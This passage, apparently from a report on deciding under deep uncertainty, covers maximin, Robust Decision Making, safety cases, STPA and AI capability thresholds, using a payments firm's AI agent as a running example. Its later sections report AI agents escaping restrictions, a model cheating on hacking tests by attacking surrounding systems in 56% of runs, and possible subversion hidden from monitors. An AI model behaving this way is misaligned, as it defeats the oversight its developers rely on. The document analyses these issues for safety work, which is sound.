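The directors now only have to decide whether the probability is above 3%. As with the safeguards, a disagreement between advisers matters only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 3%.

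The break-even chance of catastrophe depends on the other assumptions. The table shows it for two sizes of loss under full launch, with the limited-launch loss unchanged.

| Chance of the costly case | Catastrophe costs $1 billion | Catastrophe costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 0.29% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 0.18% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

If the costly case is more likely than about 36%, a limited launch is better even if catastrophe is impossible. If the loss is ten times larger, the break-even chance is about ten times smaller, so a company that can't put an upper limit on the loss can't calculate the break-even chance. Break-even analysis works best after the company has limited the damage by other means.

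A company that uses a range of probabilities, as an analyst might for Ellsberg's urn, can compare the lowest expected value of each option. If *p* is between 0.1% and 2%, full launch is worth at least $63 million and limited launch at least $53 million. If *p* could be as high as 5%, these minimums fall to $30 million and $48 million, and limited launch is better. The rule is cautious, but unlike maximin it takes account of the evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

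### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) described a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires her to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Harsanyi wrote that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

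He thought the rule's basic fault was that it can make a decision depend entirely on a very unlikely event. In the company's table, if delay cost $99 million in every case, maximin would still require delay, because limited launch could lose $100 million. The company would give up a possible $60 million profit and accept a certain $99 million loss to improve its worst outcome by $1 million.

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose the basic rules of their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought the rule suited cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. He did not recommend it for everyday decisions. The New Yorker's case does not meet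 two of Rawls's conditions, because she knows that crashes are rare and she badly wants the better job. The payments company has no reliable probability of catastrophe, but it cares a great deal about the $60 million or $100 million it could make.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do as well or nearly as well. In the company's case, delay has the highest expected value only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 41%. A follower of Keynes can answer that someone may choose caution without implicitly assigning a probability. Even so, a director who wants to delay should be able to say whether a probability that high seems believable and, if it doesn't, what else justifies giving up the profit.

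One possible justification is moral. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Harsanyi gave each person an equal chance of being anyone in society, which represents an impersonal point of view and leads to adding up everyone's utility. Rawls excluded probabilities to represent people's autonomy and their obligations to one another. Philosophers still dispute the equal-chance assumption. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman rejects the version that Lara Buchak uses in a newer form of utilitarianism.

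This reply is somewhat persuasive when the company's customers would suffer the catastrophe and its shareholders would collect the profit. An expected-value calculation lets many small gains outweigh the ruin of a few people who never agreed to the risk. The reply is a much weaker reason to use maximin when the company is risking only its own money.

### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions rarely come with a neat table of three options and three cases. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation in the United States developed, uses computers to build a much larger one. Its purpose, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to produce better decisions, not better predictions. It has four main steps:

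1. The people involved list their options, their goals and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts simulate how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
4. They revise the options to cope with those conditions, and test them again.

Suppose the payments company is unsure how many attacks on its agent will succeed each day (10 to 1,000) and how long its staff will take to notice (1 to 30 days). Each successful attack costs $20,000. In the worst combination the company loses $600 million, but if staff always notice within five days it can't lose more than $100 million. Failure therefore requires both slow detection and frequent attacks. The company can't control how often criminals attack, but it can check every transfer daily, which would limit the loss to $20 million in every future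 it tested. It can conclude this without knowing how likely the attacks are.

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to Lima, a desert city that gets about six millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, planned to spend $2.3 billion on twelve projects by 2040 and was considering two more for another $400 million. Like many utilities, it had based the plan on recent trends in demand and the past climate.

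For the first step, the utility defined success as meeting at least 90% of demand in 90% of months. It was unsure about future demand and river flows, and about whether it could build three of the projects. Two needed other authorities to cooperate, and the third would take water from the Amazon region through a tunnel.

The team then created 300 possible futures. Annual demand ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with 855 million at the time, and changes in river flow ranged from a 60% fall to a 90% rise. A computer model simulated how the existing system, each project and selected combinations would perform.

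| What Lima builds | Cost | When it meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | Never, if demand passes about 920 million cubic metres |
| Six projects | $1.24 billion | If demand is near the forecast of 1,125 million and rivers flow as in the past |
| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | Also in a few futures with higher demand or drier rivers |
| All thirteen that can be built together | $2.48 billion | In no more futures than with ten |

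The last row gave the utility a reason to drop or postpone about a quarter of its planned spending. One reservoir reduced the city's supply in dry futures because it competed for river water with a much cheaper treatment plant.

Finally, the team turned these results into a plan that could change over time. Lima would begin with three projects, costing $794 million, that appeared in all the best combinations. It would then find out whether two of the difficult projects could go ahead. If so, it would build them and one other, and add four more later if demand rose or the rivers shrank. If not, it would stop at a different set of six projects in total, because adding more from the list would help in only one of the 300 futures.

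Kalra and colleagues call the first three projects "no-regret", which overstates the case. The existing system only just met the target at 2015 levels of demand, so if demand fell and the rivers kept flowing as before, the city would have spent $794 million on projects it didn't need to meet the target. The saving of more than $600 million is the team's own estimate, measured against a plan for 2040, and some team members worked for the utility or the World Bank. Nobody can check yet whether the smaller plan will be enough.

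Perhaps the most useful result was that even with every project, Lima missed its target in many futures with high demand or dry rivers. This led the utility to reconsider measures it had left out of the analysis, such as fixing leaks and persuading people to use less water.

The share of such futures that end in failure depends on which ones analysts include, so it is not a probability. CRWUA's *Looking Beyond Risk* (2021), a presentation about the Colorado River, combined 332 simulated futures from four sources. In 30 of them (9%), Lake Powell fell below the minimum level for generating electricity by 2026. Including more dry futures would raise that percentage. Managers can more easily use the condition that leads to failure. Given the water in the reservoirs in August 2020 and no extra action, the lake would probably fall below the minimum if the river averaged 11.4 million acre-feet a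 year or less (about 14 cubic kilometres). The average for 2017–2021 was 11.5 million, so managers could see that they had almost no margin.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Colorado River's main dams, is taking the same approach in its plans for the years after 2026. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the bureau will use 400 simulated futures to look for conditions that lead to bad results, rather than to predict what will happen.

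### Info-gap theory

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory to find out how wrong an estimate can be before a decision becomes unacceptable. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error.

The payments company's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe might be 0.1%. If the directors need an expected value of at least $40 million, full launch is acceptable up to a probability of about 4% and limited launch up to 10%, so limited launch is more robust. If they need at least $55 million, full launch is acceptable up to 2.7% and limited launch only up to 0.6%, so full launch is more robust. The directors should see both results, because they may have chosen the minimum without much thought.

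The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long argued that info-gap theory is a form of maximin under another name, and that it tests options only near an estimate that may be a wild guess. Suppose the company expects a million customers. The first computer system works with 800,000 to 1.2 million customers, and the second with 900,000 to 10 million. The first can tolerate an error of 200,000 in either direction, but the second only 100,000. Info-gap analysis would therefore favour the first system, although the second works over a far wider range.

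Ben-Haim replies that maximin needs a known worst case, while info-gap theory sets no limit on how wrong the estimate may be. Analysts do use the two methods differently for this reason, but his reply doesn't answer the objection about the starting point. The starting point matters little when an option's results only get worse as a risk rises, as with *p* above. In other cases the company should repeat the analysis from several estimates, which makes the method more like RDM.

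The DMDU Society's *DMDU 2018 Annual Meeting Booklet* (2019) describes a textbook that includes info-gap theory and RDM among five approaches to planning under deep uncertainty. Ordinary risk managers use them much less. Kutej and Rass left info-gap theory, RDM and imprecise probability out of their main classification.

### Scenarios and reverse stress tests

Scenario planning is a less mathematical way to test a strategy. A group picks a few important uncertainties, writes a small number of consistent stories about how they might turn out, and asks how its plans would do in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s, its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, so its managers had already considered such a crisis when prices jumped in 1973.

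One well-known success doesn't show how often the method works, and a few scenarios can't cover as many combinations as Lima's 300 futures. But scenarios cost much less than a computer model, and they can include things that are hard to model, such as a change in what customers will trust. A team could begin with scenarios and simulate only the ones that threaten its plans.

In a reverse stress test, managers assume that their own business has failed and work backwards to find what could have caused it, so they do not have to choose how severe a crisis to test. An ordinary stress test may miss the danger because someone chose too mild a crisis, as Lehman Brothers did when it left out commercial property. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010.

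The smaller payments firm could ask what would destroy its £10 million of capital. If the £20,000 daily cap works, its agent would have to lose the maximum for 500 days in a row without anyone acting, so its managers can focus on how the cap might fail, such as through an outage or an impatient manager switching it off. They don't need the probabilities in a fault tree to decide that no one should be able to switch off the cap alone.

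### The precautionary principle

Governments face similar choices when a new product or technology might harm the public. One response is the precautionary principle, which grew out of environmental law. Governments adopted a version of its weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to the weak form, since an expected-value calculation can also justify precautions against uncertain harm, but it gives no standard for how much precaution is enough.

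In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this, saying that activities should not proceed when their potential harm is not fully understood. This standard could permanently ban an AI agent, because a firm needs a long record without incidents to show that incidents are rare, and it can't collect that record while the agent is switched off.

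The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including the ban. If the company delays its agent, clerks will go on sending money to the wrong accounts and criminals may steal money that the agent would have protected, so the company can't prove that delay is safe either. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

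Supporters can answer that familiar risks deserve different treatment. The company knows roughly how much its clerks' mistakes cost, and no clerk is likely to lose $1 billion. This answer is good when the existing danger is limited but poor when that danger is also severe, as when a regulator must decide whether to allow a new vaccine during a deadly epidemic.

Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcome but also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed another narrow version, which uses Rawls's conditions for maximin and covers only realistic threats.

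The payments company could apply a rule of this kind by excluding any option that might lose $500 million or more, which would rule out full launch. The directors could then choose between limited launch and delay on ordinary grounds, much as ALARP allows costs to count once a risk is below the unacceptable level. The choice of limit matters, because a $50 million limit would also rule out limited launch.

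They also need Gardiner's restriction to realistic threats, since with enough imagination they could connect almost any option to a disaster. Delay, for example, might allow a careless rival to take over the market and cause an even bigger failure. Calling that story unrealistic is a rough judgement about probability. Applying the narrow principle therefore still requires some judgement of probability, but a much easier one than choosing between 0.1% and 1%.

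### What these methods still need

All these methods depend on someone imagining the right futures, because adding one future can change the decision as much as changing the rule. The company's table omits the case where a rival launches first and takes its customers. Suppose that full launch would then earn $100 million, limited launch would earn $50 million and delay would lose $300 million. That loss would become delay's worst outcome, so even under maximin the company would switch from delay to limited launch.

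An incomplete list of options can be just as misleading. If the company could run a small pilot that pays 2, −2 and −9 in the original three cases, the pilot would beat delay in each case, so there would be no reason to delay under any of the rules above.

The payoffs for delay also assume that the company learns nothing while it waits. Suppose instead that spending $10 million on tests would reveal which case is true, and the company could then choose the best way to launch, or not launch at all. Delay would then pay 90, 10 and −10. With the costly case at 10%, delay would always beat limited launch, and it would beat full launch whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 0.3%. Real tests would reveal much less, particularly about rare failures, but the calculation is a reason to find out what the company could learn before treating delay as a pure cost.

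Finally, someone has to rank the outcomes. Maximin requires only an order from best to worst, while regret and expected value require amounts on a common scale. A pass mark such as Lima's needs less detail, but it treats a city that receives 89% of its water the same as one that receives 40%.

Suppose the catastrophic case under limited launch also exposes 10,000 customers' addresses, a harm which the analysts forgot to include. A director who values each address at $1,000 would add $10 million to the loss. The greatest regret for limited launch would then be $100 million, still below delay's $110 million, so she would choose limited launch. A colleague who values each address at $5,000 would add $50 million. The greatest regret for limited launch would then be $140 million, so he would choose delay.

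## Safety cases and hazard analysis

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator has to make the argument, and under the strictest rules a regulator must accept it before the system runs. Missing evidence therefore counts against the operator. A risk register requires only a score, which can be a guess, so the payments firm's AI agent can run for years without anyone deciding that it is safe, as long as nobody gives it a score bad enough to stop it.

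### A safety case for the agent

The main statement in a safety case is called the top claim. An argument links the top claim to smaller claims, and evidence supports each of those. A good case also lists its assumptions and the reasons a claim might be false, which are called rebuttals.

Suppose the firm's top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe to pay suppliers' invoices until its review on 1 March. The directors define "acceptably safe" to mean that a single fault can't cost more than £40,000 and that the firm will refund its customers in full. The argument is that the agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day, and that staff will find any unauthorised transfer by the end of the next day and switch the agent off. A fault would therefore last two days at most.

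| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than £20,000 a day | Engineers told it to exceed the cap in several ways, and the payment system refused each time | All its payments pass through the cap | An outage or an impatient manager could disable the cap |
| Staff find any unauthorised transfer by the end of the next day | Staff found all 60 false transfers that a colleague had hidden among real ones | Real errors are no harder to spot | Staff may have been unusually alert during the test |
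| Staff can stop the agent at once | Monthly drills | The supplier's computers obey the command | Payments already in the queue may still go out |

If staff find all 60 false transfers, the result rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. If they still missed one in twenty wrong transfers in practice, a fault that made one wrong transfer a day would sometimes continue into a third day and could cost £60,000. The directors would have to add another check or change the figure in the top claim.

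Because of the cap and the stopping rule, the argument works however many hostile invoices criminals send, so the firm doesn't have to estimate the number of attacks.

Engineers can also use the rebuttals to decide what to fix. They can make the payment system refuse every transfer while the cap isn't responding, and require two managers to disable the cap. But the case covers only money, so the firm would need a separate argument about customers' addresses. A refund may also arrive too late for a customer who had wages to pay.

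### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. British inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators instead be required to demonstrate that each platform was safe, as nuclear sites and large chemical plants on land already did in some form.

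Regulations in 1992 made this a legal duty. An operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that also applies to nuclear plants. It could not run the platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, accepted the safety case.

A safety case can also give false comfort. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot air duct. The defence company BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved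 assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Ministry of Defence had paid QinetiQ to act as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work when it should not have. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe. He also wanted them to be short and written by the people who ran the aircraft rather than by contractors.

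### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. This is weaker evidence for safety cases than it looks. The industry was about 25 years old at the time of the disaster. Even if the rate had stayed at one such disaster every 25 years, there would have been about a one in five chance of none in the next 38 years.

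International comparisons offer slightly better evidence. In 2011 the American presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The United States relied mainly on detailed rules. However, the European figure includes Norway, which also expects operators to manage their own risks but doesn't require British-style safety cases. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for making operators responsible for safety than for the safety case itself.

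An accepted safety case also doesn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that operators varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in a 2011 paper that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare one or gave opinions about them, and did not test whether they worked. That is still a reasonable summary. Regulators usually introduce safety cases along with new inspectors and equipment, while people still remember a disaster, and nobody has convincingly separated the effect of safety cases from these other influences.

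### STPA and a control loop

Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, when sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, the software treated the signal as touchdown, and the engines shut off about 40 metres above the ground. A fault tree that included only component failures would miss this accident.

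In STPA, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, the actions each controller can take, and the feedback each receives. For each action, they ask how it could be unsafe and what might cause that. None of these steps requires failure probabilities.

One control loop at the payments firm consists of a duty manager, the agent and a daily report. The report compares every transfer with the customer's request, and the manager uses it to decide whether to switch the agent off.

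| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't take it when she should | The agent keeps making wrong payments | The report takes the customer's request from a summary that the agent wrote | Compare transfers with the customer's original message |
| She takes it when it does harm | She stops the agent halfway through a customer's payroll | She can't see which payments are unfinished | Show her the unfinished payments |
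| She takes it too late | The bank has already sent the payments | The report arrives an hour after the bank's deadline | Run the report before the deadline |
| She ends it too soon | She restarts the agent before engineers find the cause | Nobody has told her that they are still looking | Require the engineers' approval to restart |

The agent's summary is the most dangerous of these causes. Misreading a request is one of the agent's most likely mistakes, and if it reads £500 as £5,000, its summary will match its payment and the report will show nothing wrong. The staff got a perfect score on the test with 60 false transfers, but that test could not have revealed this problem because the colleague who planted them changed the transfers and left the summaries alone.

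Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner compared STPA with two older methods in a 2015 experiment with 21 students. Those using STPA identified a wider range of software safety requirements, but they took longer. The students were beginners working on small systems, so the result may not apply to experienced engineers.

STPA also gives a manager no way to rank its findings. An analysis of a large system can identify hundreds of unsafe actions, and the firm still has to decide which ones justify an expensive remedy. The four remedies above are cheap enough that the firm can adopt them all without ranking them. STPA can also miss a hazard if the diagram is wrong, for example if it omits a way for the agent to send money.

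### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that build products on someone else's model. The payments firm is one of these companies, and would have to write its own case knowing little about how its supplier trained the model.

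Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), which shows how a developer could argue that a model is safe because it can't do enough to help with a cyber attack. The developer describes how attackers might use the model, chooses test tasks that represent each use, and shows that the model fails them. The argument no longer holds once a model is capable enough to pass.

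*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), another paper with AISI authors, considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak data. The safety case doesn't assume that the model is weak or well behaved. A team plays a hostile model and tries to defeat the safeguards. The developer then has to argue that the team tried at least as hard and as skilfully as the model could, and that the safeguards will work as well in real use as in the test.

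Such claims are harder to support for AI than for aircraft. Engineers know what each part of an aircraft is for, but AI developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. The researchers compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. They want research into AI systems that engineers can verify are safe, so that developers could meet firm requirements. The payments firm's cap is already a firm requirement, because it limits the agent's payments without anyone having to understand the model.

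OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI did not claim this documentation would always amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

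The documentation should explain how OpenAI trains a model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval process. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

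OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had strengthened its defences during the pause but was still putting the new guidelines into practice, so the restart provides little evidence of how they work. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reported that an earlier review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

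By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to include safety cases in their research and risk policies.

OpenAI's own executives accept or reject its cases, whereas a North Sea operator has to satisfy a regulator. Britain has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute wanted to help develop good practice, not to impose requirements. A month later, a parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of safety evidence before release among ten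 gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee wants compulsory assessments with independent scrutiny and a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a system's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### How far to trust the argument

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough to fill the document. She would rather have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in STPA. The two approaches can work together. At the payments firm, the control-loop analysis produced the best rebuttal to the claim that staff would find every unauthorised transfer.

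Organisations usually counter confirmation bias with independent challenge, but the Nimrod's independent adviser endorsed a safety case full of unfinished work. OpenAI's rule that the team must reply to the dissent report is an improvement, because ignoring a written objection is harder than leaving one out. However, the dissenter still works for the company and may hesitate to delay a colleague's project. An outside reviewer is freer to object but may see less of the evidence.

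More basically, nobody can rebut a claim about a hazard they haven't thought of. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement but was uneasy about their reliance on listing risks. He doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario, and that separate risk models should supply them with hazards. Murray and colleagues suggest using such models as evidence for a claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". The models would make the list of hazards longer and easier to check, but that claim would still be the weakest in most AI safety cases.

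Even when the list is complete, small doubts add up. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI has invited to assess its models, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
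- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

If a safety case depends on four independent claims all being true, and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only 81% sure of the whole case. With ten such claims, they should be only 60% sure, and they would have to be about 99.9% sure of each claim to be 99% sure of all ten.

These sums assume that the doubts are unrelated. Without that assumption, if ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Apollo's claims are clearly related, because if a model can hide its reasoning from the monitors, a clean record in tests and internal use is also much weaker evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for their own risk models, but believe that ranges and simulation still allow them to make some top claims with high confidence. Their method works well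 for uncertainty about a quantity, such as the number of attackers, but doesn't help with the possibility that the argument itself is wrong.

The possibility that a safety argument is flawed can matter more than the risk the argument is about. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of disaster, and reviewers are 95% sure that the calculation is sound. If it isn't, they think the chance might be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the calculation is unsound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about particle colliders in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

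One response is to support the top claim in several separate ways, each sufficient on its own. This helps only if the supports don't fail together. The payments firm's cap and transfer checks could, because they share a data centre, so the firm would gain more from moving the checks elsewhere than from adding another safeguard in the same building.

Another reply is to record the doubts instead of turning them into a percentage. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method in which confidence grows as engineers eliminate specific reasons for doubt. Engineers can learn what to investigate from a doubt such as "the report may rely on the agent's own summary", but not from "95% confident". A list of doubts is useful only if it can stop the system from running, since the Nimrod's safety case also listed open hazards and the aircraft kept flying. The payments firm could require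 an answer to every doubt about the cap before the agent handles customers' money, and stop the agent if a new doubt appears.

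## Capability thresholds at AI developers

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards or a halt. Most AI developers name something dangerous that a model might become able to do, such as helping a chemistry student make a nerve agent, and say which safeguards they will add once a model can do it. They do not state a tolerable rate of disaster, whereas an aviation regulator can begin with one, such as one disaster per billion flight hours for each system failure.

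The payments firm could set a capability threshold too. Its supplier plans to let the next model open bank accounts, so the firm could decide now not to install any such model until two employees have to approve each new account. It can apply this rule before any customer loses money, and without knowing how often the model would open an account by mistake. But the directors still would not know how much risk remained after the two employees' review.

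### From a test result to a safeguard

Developers give a model tasks that resemble part of a dangerous activity, such as finding flaws in a web browser. Staff and outside experts then judge from the results whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

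| Developer | Example of a threshold | What the developer does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters dangerous requests, exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways round the filters, and guards the model against theft |
| OpenAI | "Critical" in cybersecurity: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Adds safeguards during development as well as before release |
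| Google DeepMind | The model gives attackers enough help with major cyber attacks to add severe harm | Tightens security and reviews a safety case before release |

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A complete risk tolerance would also state how likely such harm may be before OpenAI has to stop, which the framework does not do.

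Because tests can understate what a model can do, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous.

Anthropic used to specify a list of controls for each capability level. It found such lists too rigid for future models, and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, which is close to a safety case. It also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The rule "if the model can do this, add that" therefore leaves room for judgement about both whether a model has the capability and which controls to add.

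### Deriving thresholds from a tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first state its risk tolerance, for example at most a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then choose a key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The control indicator might be the number of times a month that users get round the model's restrictions.

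Given the tolerance and the test score, a risk model determines how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year try to use an AI model to damage a power grid, and that their attempts are independent. A weaker model gives each group a 5% chance of success if nothing stops the group from using it, and a stronger model gives each a 15% chance. To keep the yearly chance of any success at 10%, the safeguards must stop these shares of the groups:

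| AI model | 20 groups a year | 200 groups a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (5% chance each) | 89.5% | 98.9% |
| Stronger (15% chance each) | 96.5% | 99.6% |

If the developer can't reach the required figure, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development. They expect this to matter in practice because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and developers may have to limit the model's abilities instead. They also want developers to watch indicators outside the company, such as how much criminals use AI. In their example, a rise from 20 groups to 200 would make the old safeguards inadequate even though the model had not changed.

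The developer can measure the test score, but the number of groups and their chances of success are estimates. Campos and colleagues give their own example of a complete rule, in which a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking tasks would need a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They call the rule fictional and say such links between ability and risk are still hard to establish. SaferAI, the group behind the proposal, later tried to estimate some of these links in its models of cyber attacks.

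The proposal's main benefit is exposing the choice of tolerance to criticism. A 10% annual chance of an event means a 65% chance of at least one in ten years, which many people would reject once they saw it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the figure through a democratic process. Until they do, developers set a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

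### What a threshold leaves out

Developers have good reasons to use capability thresholds while risk estimates are so poor. They can test a model's capabilities before anyone has misused it. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree that a model needs strong safeguards once it can help amateurs make a biological weapon.

The same ability can pose very different risks. A model that writes working cyberattacks is less dangerous if ten vetted security firms can use it than if 100 million people can. The danger also depends on how many people want to attack and whether their targets have fixed the flaws those attacks exploit.

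A model's risk depends on how it tends to behave as well as on its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests. Astra, a later and more capable model, never tried. An assessment based only on ability would rate Astra as more dangerous, yet it behaved better in this test. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Astra might have recognised that it was being tested and held back for that reason.

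Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI addresses part of this problem. It depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what the system can access, as well as on its ability to act on its own and deceive people. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access.

Another gap arises when developers consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. This is sensible, because withholding a model does not protect anyone from an equally capable one that is already free to download. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first check that the overall danger would not rise meaningfully.

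Small increases in risk can compound into a large one. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and a rule lets developers release any model that raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. If four developers each release six models, the annual chance could reach almost 10% without any of them breaking the rule.

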